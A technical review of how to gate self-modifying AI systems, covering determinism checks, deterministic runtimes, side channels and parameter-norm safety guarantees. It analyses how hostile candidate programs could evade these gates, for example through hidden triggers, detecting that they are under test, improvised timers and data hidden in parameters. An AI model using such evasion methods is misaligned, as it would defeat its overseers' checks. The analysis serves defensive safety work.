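where *p* is the probability that a single run deviates. For *p* = 0.01, the gate needs 299 runs to reach 95%. A useful rule of thumb is 3/*p*, so a deviation in one run out of a thousand takes about 3,000 runs.

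This is practical for the robot controller, since 300 thorough simulations take about two minutes, though 500 candidates would take 17 hours. It isn't feasible for the learning rules of Sygkounas and colleagues, because training each candidate 300 times would take about 15 days per generation.

Auditors can use the same formula. In Cankaya's analysis, *p* is the share of its records that an operator falsifies. If *p* is one in a thousand, an auditor who recomputes 3,200 randomly chosen records has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total.

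The formula applies only if the runs are independent. If a program misbehaves on one day in a hundred, 300 runs on the same afternoon amount to a single trial, and 300 runs with the same batch size don't test other batch sizes. More runs help only with causes that vary between them.

### Repeatable programs with triggers

A harmful program can produce the same result every time. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent that writes research code, notes that executing code shows that it runs without error, not that its result is correct. A second run doesn't show correctness either, because a determinism check only compares the program's two results with each other.

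A trigger, a particular input or condition under which hidden behaviour appears, makes the problem worse. Here is a harmless example:

```python
def greet(name, date):
    if date == "2027-01-01":
        return "Happy New Year, " + name
    if name == "Rumpelstiltskin":
        return "You guessed it!"
    return "Hello, " + name
```

Suppose the gate fixes the date at 5 December 2026 and tests 20 common names 300 times each. All 6,000 runs return an ordinary greeting, and the results for each name match. Testing 6,000 different names once each would be a better use of the same time, but if one name in a million is the trigger, the chance of finding it is only 0.6%.

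The determinism check passes even when a test input triggers a hidden condition, if the output is the same each time. If Rumpelstiltskin is among the test names, the program returns "You guessed it!" on all 300 runs, and the hashes match. Detecting the error requires knowing what the program should have returned. An update function could use the same kind of condition to take a step a thousand times too large for one particular gradient, and it would pass the check because it would take the same step every time.

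A trigger can also respond to the test itself. Karvonen and colleagues warn that if users check a provider only with randomness switched off, the provider could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for all the others. Rounding errors can also reveal a test. Cankaya treats them as a fingerprint of the hardware and software, which helps auditors, but a program could compute the same fingerprint and behave well only on the test machine. Repeating the test on that machine would not expose the program, so the gate should test candidates on the hardware that will run them.

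Training can also store triggers in a network's weights. For triggers in code, it helps to know everything the program can read. `greet` receives the date as an argument, so a tester can see that the date might matter and try different ones. A tester gets no such hint from a program that reads the clock itself, unless it runs in an environment that withholds the clock.

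## Runtimes that remove variation altogether

A runtime is the software that executes a program and connects it to the rest of the machine. Under enforced determinism, the runtime withholds the clock and every other source of variation, so two runs on the same inputs can't differ. A gate that checks for determinism by repeating runs may need hundreds of them to catch a rare deviation, but with enforced determinism it needs only one because the runtime prevents deviations.

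The determinism check then no longer rejects anything. The update function that multiplies the gradient by `random.random()` gets the same numbers on every run and passes. Repeating runs is still a good way to test the runtime itself, since the guarantee holds only if its designers have found every source of variation.

### What the runtime has to control

Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducible Containers*, describe DetTrace, a container that runs ordinary Linux programs unchanged and makes their results depend only on the files they start with. It intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and returns repeatable answers:

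| Source of variation | What DetTrace does |
|---|---|
| clock | returns a count of how often the program has read the time |
| random numbers | supplies them from a generator with a fixed seed |
| threads | runs the threads of each process one at a time, in a repeatable order |
| file order | sorts every directory by name |
| file numbers and time stamps | substitutes its own numbering |
| processor details | reports a simple machine with one core |
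| network | raises an error |

Memory addresses vary too, because operating systems load programs at random locations to make attacks harder. A program that sorts objects by address may order them differently on each run.

It's easy to miss an entry in such a list. When Navarro Leija and colleagues compared software builds on two types of machine, they found that Linux reported different sizes for directories with identical contents. They had missed this earlier because all their tests used one type of machine. After they fixed it, all 1,000 packages in the comparison came out identical. A full disk can still end one run and not another, so they guarantee only that two runs agree unless at least one crashes.

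### Counting instructions instead of seconds

A time limit brings the clock back in. If a candidate needs 4.9 seconds on an idle machine and the limit is five, it will pass or fail depending on what else the machine is doing. The runtime can count instructions instead. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions*, a 2026 paper on control programs for mobile networks, describes the usual method, in which a tool inserts extra code into the program before it runs:

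```text
before each stretch of code without jumps:
    subtract the cost of its instructions from the budget
    budget is below zero -> stop
```

The budget is often called gas or fuel. A program that exceeds it stops at the same instruction on every run. The `for` loop that appended to its own list would therefore always stop with the list at the same length, provided memory didn't run out first.

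Reading the count from the processor would be faster, but most hardware counters aren't exact. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) report that no x86 processor they knew of counted completed instructions repeatably. For example, the processor may count an instruction twice if it has to fetch a page of memory and restart the instruction. They instead used the number of conditional branches, which modern Intel processors did count repeatably.

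Some instructions take far longer than others, so a gate with an instruction budget still needs a time limit as a backstop. The time limit should be high enough that candidates almost never reach it, and the gate should rerun any that do.

### Why blockchains need identical results

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers, called nodes, maintain without a central authority. Some blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts, that can move money. Every node runs each contract, and all of them must compute the same balances. If a contract could read each node's own clock, the nodes would compute different balances, so a contract that needs the time reads it from the shared record instead. The Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs Ethereum's contracts, also avoids rounding differences by using only whole numbers.

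WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a low-level instruction format that compilers can produce from many programming languages. Some blockchains run contracts in it. A Wasm program numbers its memory from zero, so it has no access to the machine's real addresses. It can reach the outside world only through functions that the host supplies. It has to list these functions in advance, so a gate can confirm before running a candidate that it has no access to a clock.

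The WebAssembly specification still leaves a few results open, including the exact bit pattern of "not a number" (NaN), the result of calculations such as 0/0. In the 64-bit format, about 9 × 10¹⁵ bit patterns mean NaN, and the one produced depends on the processor. WebAssembly contributors noted that x86 processors keep the first of two NaN inputs, while ARM processors sometimes keep the second. A program that reads the result's bits as a whole number can therefore behave differently on the two kinds of processor.

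Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution*, the documentation of a widely used Wasm runtime, explains how to close these gaps:

- Wasmtime can replace every NaN with one fixed pattern, which makes calculations with decimals somewhat slower.
- Some "relaxed" instructions, which process several numbers at once, may give different results on different processors. Wasmtime can force one result at some cost in speed, or disable them.
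- A request for more memory may succeed or fail depending on what the host has free. The host can reserve the maximum at the start, so that a shortage shows up before the program runs.
- Wasmtime recommends fuel for stopping long programs, because its other method, based on epochs, can stop them at different points.

WebAssembly's design notes list the values read by threads that share memory as another source of variation. The simplest solution is to disable these threads.

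Version 3.0 of the standard includes a deterministic profile, which prescribes the results for NaNs and relaxed instructions. Rossberg (2025) describes Wasm under this profile as "fully deterministic, reproducible, and portable", but WebAssembly's *Profiles* notes that requests for memory can still fail unpredictably. This hardly matters for the robot controller, whose 240 parameters take up less than two kilobytes. Its update function could run with a fixed amount of memory, an instruction budget and no host functions.

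### Containers, recordings and their cost

Navarro Leija and colleagues tested DetTrace on 15,761 Debian Linux packages, building each one twice under deliberately different conditions. Without DetTrace, the two builds matched for only 24% of the packages, even after the researchers removed the time stamps. With DetTrace, 77% of the packages finished building, and the two builds matched for all of those. The rest took too long or used something DetTrace doesn't support, such as network connections or threads that wait by looping.

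Builds took 3.49 times as long overall. The slowdown depends mainly on how often a program makes system calls, and one compute-heavy biology program ran less than 2% slower. Meta (2022) later developed the same approach into Hermit, an open-source system.

A record-and-replay system instead lets the program run normally, records everything that varies, and supplies the same values during a replay. O'Callahan and colleagues built one called rr, which programmers use to track down intermittent bugs. Recording took less than twice the normal time in four of their five tests. The fifth, a large parallel build, took 7.85 times as long, partly because rr runs only one thread at a time.

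*Themis* (2026) describes a system that replays an entire virtual machine, and shows that reading the processor's time counter can be enough to break a replay. The test program read the counter 100 times. When it read the real counter, nine replays left the machine in nine different states. When the system supplied the readings, all nine replays ended in the same state, with every bit of memory and disk identical.

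A recording is useful for audits, but it shows only that one run can be repeated. The program reads the real clock while rr records, so a trigger that depends on the date can stay inactive in the recording and in every replay.

Neither DetTrace nor rr is safe against hostile programs. DetTrace reports to programs that the processor lacks certain unpredictable instructions, but a hostile program can ignore this and run them anyway. The results of some of these instructions depend on when the processor receives an interrupt. A Wasm program can't run them directly because the Wasm format doesn't include them, which makes Wasm a better basis for a gate that must withstand attacks.

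### Side channels into and out of a program

A side channel carries information through physical effects, such as running time or power use, instead of through a program's declared inputs and outputs. Security engineers generally assume that nobody can close them all. *Side-channels*, an online essay about containing AI systems, argues that this assumption holds only for information leaving a computation. An outside observer can use accurate clocks, microphones and magnetic sensors, but a program inside a deterministic runtime has no instruments. If the machine computes correctly, the result depends only on the explicit inputs and would be the same on any other machine, so it can't contain information about the machine that ran the program.

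Research on shared servers supports the argument. In *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds*, Aviram, Hu and colleagues (2010) explain that a timing attack needs a reference clock and something whose speed the victim affects. For example, an attacker's program can fill a processor's cache, a small fast memory, wait while the victim's program runs, and then time how long its own data takes to read. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the victim used, which can reveal an encryption key. Without a clock, the attacker's program can read the same data but learns nothing from the delay.

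A runtime that removes the official clock also has to control threads, because one thread can add 1 to a counter in a loop while another thread reads the counter as a clock.

One reader of the essay raised the objection of Spectre, a family of attacks in which code on a web page reads memory that the browser should keep from it. The author replied that such attacks rely on timers and shared memory that browsers provide, and that a deterministic runtime would withhold both. The reader answered that a program might improvise a timer from a hardware fault, such as the tendency of some memory chips to flip bits when a program writes to neighbouring cells very often. That would get around the author's argument, which assumes that the machine computes correctly. The reader didn't claim that this particular attack would work, but nobody can rule out all such attacks on ordinary hardware.

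Random memory errors are a smaller concern. The author cites rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours and estimates that training GPT-3, an older language model, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults for the whole run is therefore 0.0002 to 0.06. Training runs a hundred times as long might have a few faults, but a randomly flipped bit gives a program almost no information about the world.

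Another objection is that rounding errors can reveal how the machine divides a sum between its cores. One reply was that the errors reveal little, because computers anywhere would probably use similar binary arithmetic. But enforced determinism only makes the errors identical on every run, so a program can still extract something about the runtime's design from them. It may not even need to, because a language model that writes candidates already contains a lot of information about common hardware and can put it into the code. The essay's argument also depends on careful selection of the data a system receives, and its author notes that large collections of web text don't meet this condition.

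Outputs remain a much wider channel. The robot controller's 240 parameters contain 15,360 bits. An update function could hide the same part of its training data in the parameters' last digits on every run, with almost no effect on how the robot moves.

An outside observer can also measure how long the program takes. Aviram and colleagues suggest releasing results only at fixed intervals. If a job takes at most a minute and its result comes out on a whole second, there are 60 possible release times, so the timing reveals at most log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. With releases every millisecond, the limit is about 15.9 bits. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) describes a system that runs whole operating systems this way, with a clock based on instruction counts and delayed outputs. It slowed some compute-heavy work by less than 10%, but interactive programs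 slowed down more because every reply had to wait for the end of an interval.

### Machine learning on GPUs

Most of these systems leave out GPUs. O'Callahan and colleagues disable direct access to them, and Navarro Leija and colleagues trained their test networks on CPUs. Under DetTrace, one network took 17.49 times as long to train as it did normally on 16 cores, but only 1.51 times as long as it did on a single thread. Most of the slowdown therefore came from losing parallel threads.

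To produce the same result every time, GPU code must either add numbers in a fixed order or make the order irrelevant. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that always adds numbers in the same pairs, then adds the pair totals in pairs, and so on, so the result is the same however many GPUs share the work. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes an alternative that splits each number into small integers. Computers add integers exactly, so the order doesn't affect their sum.

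A fixed order can be much slower. In matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, *LLM-42* measured a 63% drop in speed, from 527 to 194 trillion operations per second. The side-channel essay predicted no noticeable slowdown for a laboratory that cared about determinism. The low overhead reported for DeepSeek-V4 suggests this is achievable, at least for developers who write their own GPU code.

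These methods make cooperative code repeatable, but they don't confine hostile code. GPUs have their own cycle counters, and GPU threads can race each other. A candidate allowed to supply its own GPU code can probably build a clock from either. A runtime that offers only a fixed set of deterministic operations avoids this, but it also prevents the system from developing faster ones.

### Approval in one runtime and use in another

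If the gate approves a candidate in a deterministic runtime and the system then deploys it in an ordinary one, the program can behave in ways the approval doesn't cover. Two threads that took turns during the test may overwrite each other's results, and a program that read a fixed date during the test will read the real one. WebAssembly's *Profiles* asks compilers to produce code that is also correct without the deterministic profile, but a test under that profile tries only one of the permitted results.

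*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites measurements in which the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter language model varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size and the number and type of GPUs.

A hostile program can also detect that it is being tested. DetTrace's clock, for example, advances by exactly one unit per reading, which no real clock does. A more convincing imitation is unlikely to solve this. *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) argues that any software layer between a program and the hardware must either use measurable resources or behave differently from the real machine. A deterministic runtime can hide the time it adds only by supplying an artificial clock, which a program can recognise.

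A safer approach is to deploy the program in the same runtime and pass in any outside data it needs as explicit inputs. Aviram and colleagues propose this for web services, where the host attaches the current time to each request. The robot controller could receive its sensor readings and the time the same way. The gate could then test the controller with many dates, and an auditor could replay any decision from the recorded inputs.

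Even then, the real inputs may differ from the tested ones. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proposes replayable records for AI agents, points out that a faithful replay doesn't show that the outside world is still the same. If somebody moves an obstacle, the controller will still respond to the same sensor readings exactly as it did in the test, and may hit it.

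## How a bound on parameter change can guarantee behaviour

A controller in a deterministic runtime responds to the same sensor readings in the same way until its parameters change. If we know how strongly its behaviour depends on those parameters, a parameter norm bound can guarantee that a safe controller stays safe on the tested cases. The calculation is simple, but the constant that measures this dependence is hard to determine.

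### Four kinds of bound

In the formulas below, θ₀ and θ are again the anchor and the new parameters, θₜ are the parameters after *t* changes, and *W*₀ and *W* are one layer's weight matrix before and after the change.

| Bound | Formula | A change it permits |
|---|---|---|
| total size | ‖θ‖ ≤ *R* | reversing the sign of every weight |
| distance from the anchor | ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ *r* | any change shorter than *r*, in any direction |
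| size of each step | ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ ≤ *s* | many small steps the same way |
| spectral norm, per layer | ‖*W* − *W*₀‖₂ ≤ *c* | a small change to every layer at once |

Reversing the signs of the earlier weights (1, 2, 2) leaves their length at 3 but moves them 6 units.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply the length of an input. A matrix that multiplies one input by 0.3 and another by 0.4 has a spectral norm of 0.4, while the usual norm of its entries is 0.5. For the robot controller's 12 × 12 matrix of internal weights, the usual norm can be up to √12, or about 3.5, times the spectral norm. A limit on the spectral norm therefore allows more total change if the change is spread over many directions.

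Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, show how changes to separate layers combine. Their result covers a common type of network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. Suppose the network has *d* layers and receives inputs no longer than *B*. If the change *Uᵢ* to each layer has a spectral norm of at most 1/*d* of the layer's own, the output changes by at most

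e × *B* × (‖*W*₁‖₂ × … × ‖*W_d*‖₂) × (‖*U*₁‖₂/‖*W*₁‖₂ + … + ‖*U_d*‖₂/‖*W_d*‖₂),

where e is about 2.718. Take inputs of length 1 and change every layer by 1%. If each layer has a spectral norm of 2, the limit on the output change is 0.65 for three layers and 278 for ten. If each has a norm of 1, the limit for ten layers is only 0.27. A gate for a deep network should therefore restrict the size of the layers as well as how much they change, or the guarantee soon becomes useless.

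### Rejecting a change or shrinking it

A gate can reject a candidate that exceeds the bound, or it can project the candidate, which means replacing it with the nearest setting inside the bound. For a limit *r* on the distance from the anchor, the projected setting is

θ₀ + *r* × (θ − θ₀) / ‖θ − θ₀‖.

The earlier update from (1, 2, 2) to (0.7, 2, 1.6) moved the parameters a distance of 0.5. With a limit of 0.4, projection scales the change to four fifths of its length and gives (0.76, 2, 1.68).

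Projection makes use of candidates that the gate would otherwise discard, but each projected candidate is new and unscored. A change that helps at full size may be useless once shrunk, so the gate should measure performance after projecting. For the robot controller, projecting the standard random candidates onto a ball of radius 0.0073 would shrink each change to about 5% of its original size.

Projecting after every training step works better, because the rest of the training can then adapt to the limit. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker did this in *SafeAdapt* (2026) with small networks that cross a simulated frozen lake, a grid with holes in the ice. They trained each network on one lake, calculated a box of parameter settings that provably avoid its holes, and then trained the network further on a lake with different holes. The box gives each parameter its own permitted interval, so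 projecting means moving any parameter outside its interval to the nearest endpoint.

After ordinary retraining, the networks chose safely in 88% of the risky positions on the first lake, but only 10% of their crossings were safe. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important parameters, raised these figures to 94% and 60%. Projection raised both to 100%. The networks solved the second lake under all three methods. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas projection keeps the parameters within the bound whatever the reward.

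The guarantee covers the holes in the first lake but not those in the second. It also requires a complete list of positions and unsafe moves, which is easy to produce for a small grid and impossible for most real tasks.

### Margin divided by Lipschitz constant

The guarantee for a ball around the anchor follows from the margin *m* and the Lipschitz constant *L*. A candidate's behaviour differs from the anchor's by at most *L* × ‖θ − θ₀‖. Set the radius to *r* = *m*/*L*. For any candidate inside it,

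change in behaviour ≤ *L* × ‖θ − θ₀‖ < *L* × *m*/*L* = *m*.

The change is smaller than the distance to the nearest unsafe behaviour, so the candidate is safe on every tested case.

For the robot controller, behaviour means the robot's path, and the margin is the closest the path comes to an obstacle in 100 test runs. The radius is 0.3260 / 44.57 = 0.0073. A candidate 0.005 from the anchor can shift the path by at most 44.57 × 0.005, or 0.22, so the robot stays at least 0.10 from every obstacle. A candidate 0.01 away could shift the path by 0.45, which is more than the margin, so the calculation can't guarantee that the candidate is safe, although it may be.

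Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove a similar result for networks that classify inputs. The margin γ is the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. Any parameter change that alters the answer must have length at least γ / (√2 × *L*). The factor √2 appears because a change can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. If γ is 3 and *L* is 10, no change shorter than 0.21 can alter the answer. They also calculate the smallest edit to a single layer that produces a chosen output.

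Both guarantees apply only to the tested inputs and assume the program that uses the parameters stays the same. If the system also rewrites the code that converts the 240 numbers into forces on the robot, the old margin and constant no longer apply.

### Finding a valid constant

Scrivens estimated the constant for the robot controller by changing the parameters 250 times in random directions and 50 times along single parameters, then multiplying the largest rate of change in these trials by 2.5. This gave 44.57. If the true constant were 100, the safe radius would be 0.0033, and a gate with a radius of 0.0073 could accept an unsafe candidate.

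Random trials can easily miss the steepest direction. Suppose behaviour depended on only one direction in the 240-dimensional parameter space, and that direction combined many parameters. The steepest of 250 random trials would typically show about a fifth of the true rate, so multiplying it by 2.5 would still give only half the true rate. Real behaviour depends on more directions, which makes a large error less likely, but no number of random trials can prove that a constant is high enough.

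Scrivens also calculated constants from the controller's equations, for seven sizes of network. These are some of the resulting radii:

| Parameters | Estimated radius | Proven radius |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.063 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.026 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 0.035 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.024 | 0.00003 |

The estimated radius for 240 parameters differs from 0.0073 because this test used a different anchor. At 17,408 parameters, the proven radius is nearly 800 times smaller than the estimated one. The largest safe radius could lie anywhere between the two. All the random settings tested inside the balls were safe, but this is only weak evidence about the worst direction.

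The proven radius for the largest network, 0.00003, is almost too small to use. A change of that length, spread evenly over 17,408 parameters, moves each one by about 2 × 10⁻⁷. For a weight just above 1, that is about two steps in the usual 32-bit number format, and in a 16-bit format the change would be lost to rounding.

Even these smaller radii may need a more complete proof. Scrivens derives them from an equation for how sensitive the robot's path is to each parameter, evaluated along the anchor's path. A proof for the whole ball must also bound how much that sensitivity changes away from the anchor. A cruder general bound gave a constant 29 times as large for one controller.

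Restricting which parameters may change can enlarge the safe radius. The controller has 12 time constants, which set how quickly its internal units respond. If only these change, Scrivens estimates a safe radius of 0.987, 37 times the radius for changing all parameters in the same network.

A different approach calculates the range of possible outputs directly. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Interval bound propagation carries such ranges through the whole network. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) use it to find the largest box (a range for each parameter) in which a network still meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an old task. To protect several tasks, they calculate a box for each and keep the parameters inside all of them.

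For the frozen lake, Anisimov and colleagues apply the same method to the probabilities of the network's moves. In a position with three safe moves and one unsafe move, the network's most likely move is safe if the safe moves have a total probability above 3/4. At least one safe move then has a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe move has a probability below 1/4.

The intervals widen with every layer because the method assumes every weight takes its worst value at once. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that this can leave the early layers of a deep network practically frozen. In their tests with large language models, they kept the whole model fixed and certified only one new layer on top, which classified text. Training inside the box sometimes reduced accuracy on the new task a little.

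They also correct for the limited number of test examples. Suppose the error rate must be at most 10%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 held-out examples, the correction is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points, so the worst error rate in the box must be at most 6.1% on those examples. Scrivens's guarantee for the robot has no such correction because it covers only the 100 test runs.

### Classifiers and norm checks

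Scrivens presents the norm check as a way around a limit on classifiers. A classifier gate reduces each candidate to a set of features and accepts or rejects it on that basis. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Safe and unsafe candidates overlap, so any set of features that has a positive chance of coming from a safe candidate could also come from an unsafe one.
- The two distributions of features are not too different, according to a measure called Rényi divergence.
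- The false acceptance rate δ in round *n* is at most *c*/*nᵖ*, for some constant *c* and some *p* greater than 1.
- The distributions stay the same from round to round.

The true positive rate in each round is then at most *C* × δ^β, where *C* is a constant and β is less than 1. As the gate becomes stricter, it accepts fewer safe candidates, and its true positive rates add up to a finite total.

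For example, suppose the features of safe and unsafe candidates follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The bound then holds with β = 2/3 and *C* = e. If δ may be at most 1/*n*² in round *n*, the gate can accept no more than 13% of the safe candidates in round 10 and 0.6% in round 100. Even if every candidate were safe, it would accept fewer than ten on average over infinitely many rounds.

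The theorem doesn't cover false acceptance rates that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*). Scrivens therefore adds a limit for runs of fixed length. In a million rounds with the same bell curves and false acceptance rates that sum to 1, the best classifier's true positive rates add up to about 87, compared with 500,000 for a norm check that accepts half of the safe candidates.

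The norm check can also be described as a classifier, since it returns yes or no for each parameter setting. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the check uses all the parameters. Each complete setting is either safe or unsafe, so the two groups don't overlap, as the theorem's first assumption says they must. The same holds for any classifier that receives all 240 parameters. The theorem therefore limits gates that discard information, and the contrast between classification and verification is less sharp than Scrivens suggests.

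Scrivens tested eighteen classifiers on the robot controller, and none satisfied both conditions for endless safe improvement. At least twelve received all 240 parameters, so the theorem doesn't explain their failure. They probably had too few examples to learn such a complicated boundary. One deep network classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but in the test its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its true positive rates to only 66. Another classifier, which adapted during the run, accepted 9% of the unsafe candidates and 5% of the safe ones.

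Any classifier with a constant error rate fails the conditions, so the number of failures is less informative than it seems. In a separate test with artificial data, a classifier that accepted 86% of the safe candidates and 18.5% of the unsafe ones also failed for this reason.

The norm check accepted all 500 candidates in its main test, and none were unsafe. But Scrivens made these candidates about 30 times smaller than the ones for the classifiers. Their typical distance from the anchor was 0.005, so nearly all of them fell inside the ball. At the standard size, the norm check accepted no candidates. Two other gates, which simulated every candidate in full, accepted many safe ones and no unsafe ones, but were far slower. The norm check is therefore most useful when the proposer can improve the system through very small steps.

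### How much improvement fits inside one ball

Small steps can improve performance if they all go in a useful direction. Scrivens estimated which direction would improve the controller and took 200 small steps, projecting back whenever the distance exceeded 95% of the radius. Performance rose by 2.95% on average over five runs, with no false acceptances.

The controller moved 0.0383, which Scrivens gives as 95% of the radius, so this gain came from a ball with a radius of about 0.040, not the one with a radius of 0.0073. If the gain is roughly proportional to the distance, the smaller ball would have allowed a gain of about 0.5%. The controller also ended at the projection limit, which suggests that it could have improved further outside the ball.

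### Moving the anchor

To improve further, the system has to measure distance from a newer version. The simplest method is to limit each step and make every accepted version the next starting point, but this allows unlimited drift, and the original margin guarantees behaviour only within one radius of the original anchor. If the radius is 0.0073, 500 steps of that size in the same direction take the controller 500 radii from the anchor. If the steps go in random directions, the typical distance is still √500, or about 22 radii.

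Scrivens instead tests each new anchor before measuring from it, a method called ball chaining:

```text
repeat for each anchor:
    simulate it on every test case and measure the margin m
    estimate the Lipschitz constant L near it, and set r = m / L
    propose small improvements and accept those within r
    choose the best accepted version
    simulate that version on every test case
    it is safe with a positive margin  -> make it the next anchor
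```

With ten anchors, the robot controller's performance rose by 10.4%. In the run that Scrivens reports in detail, the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050 and the radius fell from 0.050 to 0.007, probably because shorter paths pass closer to the obstacles. Further improvement of this kind would leave less room for each later change.

For a simulated arm that reaches for a target, the margin instead nearly doubled over ten anchors, from 2.88 to 5.61, and Scrivens concludes that improvement made the system safer. But safety in this test meant a minimum average reward, so raising the reward automatically increased the margin.

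When Scrivens added physical obstacles around the arm, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001. Four of the five runs had no false acceptances, but the fifth had six in 400 checks. A correct radius allows none, so at least one of the estimated constants must have been too low.

Testing every anchor helps only if the test can detect the fault. If a change makes the robot hit an obstacle from a starting position outside the 100 test runs, the controller still passes and becomes the new anchor. The gate then measures later changes from this faulty version. A second, wider limit around the original anchor would eventually stop the drift, but it would not guarantee safety between the two limits. Adding new test cases at each anchor might reveal the fault.

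### The norm check on language models

The tests on language models used LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to a frozen model. For GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, this leaves 147,456 trainable parameters. Scrivens defined safety by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The trained model had a perplexity of 16.3, and a changed version counted as safe if its perplexity was below twice that, 32.6. This tests whether the model still works as a language model, but a model that predicts encyclopedia articles perfectly well could still give dangerous advice.

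The margin was 16.31 and the estimated constant 0.168, so *m*/*L* is about 97. Scrivens used a radius of 2.53 because the experiment capped the radius at half the anchor's length. A radius of 97 would let the parameters move by 19 times the anchor's length, and it is hard to believe that a model could still work after changing that much. The estimated constant is therefore probably much too low, and the cap kept the ball to a plausible size.

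All 50 random changes inside the capped ball were safe, and the worst reduced the margin only from 16.31 to 16.26. However, random changes are a weak test in 147,456 dimensions. The square root of 147,456 is 384, so a random change typically moves only 1/384 of its length along any given direction, or about 0.007 for a change of length 2.53. If the model became unsafe after moving 0.1 in one particular direction, 50 random changes would almost certainly miss this, but a proposer that follows a gradient could move straight in that direction. The constant has the same weakness, because Scrivens also estimated it from random directions. The companion paper by Scrivens lists the lack of tests with hostile changes among its limitations.

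In the largest experiment, Scrivens trained 1.26 million parameters added to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed within the ball around the latest anchor, so the gate accepted them without a safety test. The other 42 left the ball, and after each one Scrivens tested the model with ten prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model passed every time, and each tested version became the new anchor. The safety tests took about 21 minutes, compared with an estimated 100 minutes for testing every step.

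The parameters moved 2.583, or 234 times the radius of 0.0110. A chain of 42 balls, each centred on the edge of the last, would cover only about 42 radii. Scrivens combined separate limits for the 28 layers, which may partly explain the difference. If every layer moves by one radius, the whole list of parameters moves by √28, or about 5.3 radii. But to reach 234 this way, nearly every layer would have to move by the full amount in the same direction each time. Much of the distance probably came from the 42 steps that left the ball, which were checked only against the ten prompts.

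The radius is also doubtful because it assumes a margin of 1.0, which appears to be the share of test prompts that the model handled safely. With ten prompts, this share can only change in jumps of 0.1, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts. The norm check accepted a similar share of the steps, but the model failed 20 of the 49 safety tests. The final model scored 0.98 and counted as unsafe. Either the system kept a version that had failed its test, or the norm check accepted an unsafe step. Scrivens concludes that the guarantee doesn't depend on the choice of test, but the unsafe final model is evidence against that. The gate does save time because it can skip most tests, but it then relies on an unproven radius.

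A formula exists for the constants of such models, but it gives radii of around 0.0001. For a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B, Scrivens calculates that 2.3 ordinary training steps fit inside one ball. A gate that used this radius would have to run the safety test after every second step, so the norm check would avoid about half the tests instead of four fifths.

### A cap on capacity

A limit can also apply to the range of models that a self-modifying system could become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, study systems that can enlarge their own family of possible models, for example by adding layers. They measure a family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that it can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a flat surface have a VC dimension of 3, because they can divide three suitably placed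 points in all eight ways, but there is no set of four points that they can divide in all sixteen.

A model family with very high capacity can fit almost any training data, so a good fit is weak evidence of performance on new data. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps its general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if one finite limit bounds the capacity of every family it can reach. They propose a gate that accepts a modification only if the error on separate validation data falls by a set amount beyond the statistical uncertainty and the capacity stays below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. In one experiment, the system with the cap ended with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 without it.

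If each accepted change must reduce the true error by at least 0.01, a system that starts at an error of 0.30 and can't get below 0.10 can accept at most 20 changes. Such a gate can't meet Scrivens's requirement that accepted improvements continue forever unless the cap rises as more data arrive, and even then the error can't fall below zero. This seems sensible, since the number of accepted changes doesn't measure how much the system has improved.

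Wang and colleagues also consider changes to the learning rule, and limit the sum of all its step sizes. If the gradients are bounded, this limits the total drift, which a limit on each step does not. The robot controller's update function that shortens large gradients caps their length at 5 and uses a step size of 0.01. If its step sizes may add up to at most 1, it can take 100 steps, which together move the parameters by at most 5.

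That is still far outside the safe radius of 0.0073, because the limit is meant to keep performance on new data close to performance on the training data. The capacity cap doesn't protect safety either. All settings of the controller's 240 parameters belong to the same family, so moving from a safe setting to one that makes the controller hit every obstacle leaves the capacity unchanged. A family whose only member is a controller that always drives forward at full force has a VC dimension of zero, so it would pass any cap.

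## Why a small parameter change can still be harmful

The safe radius around an anchor protects behaviour only on the tested inputs. A much smaller edit than people expect may change the answer to one other input, and Evans and Tanner calculate exactly how small that edit can be when only one layer changes.

### The smallest edit that changes one answer

Take the last layer of a network that chooses between two answers. It receives a list of numbers *z* from the layer below and multiplies it by a weight matrix *W* to get a score, or logit, for each answer. To change the scores by *d*, the smallest possible edit is

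Δ*W* = *d* *z*ᵀ / ‖*z*‖².

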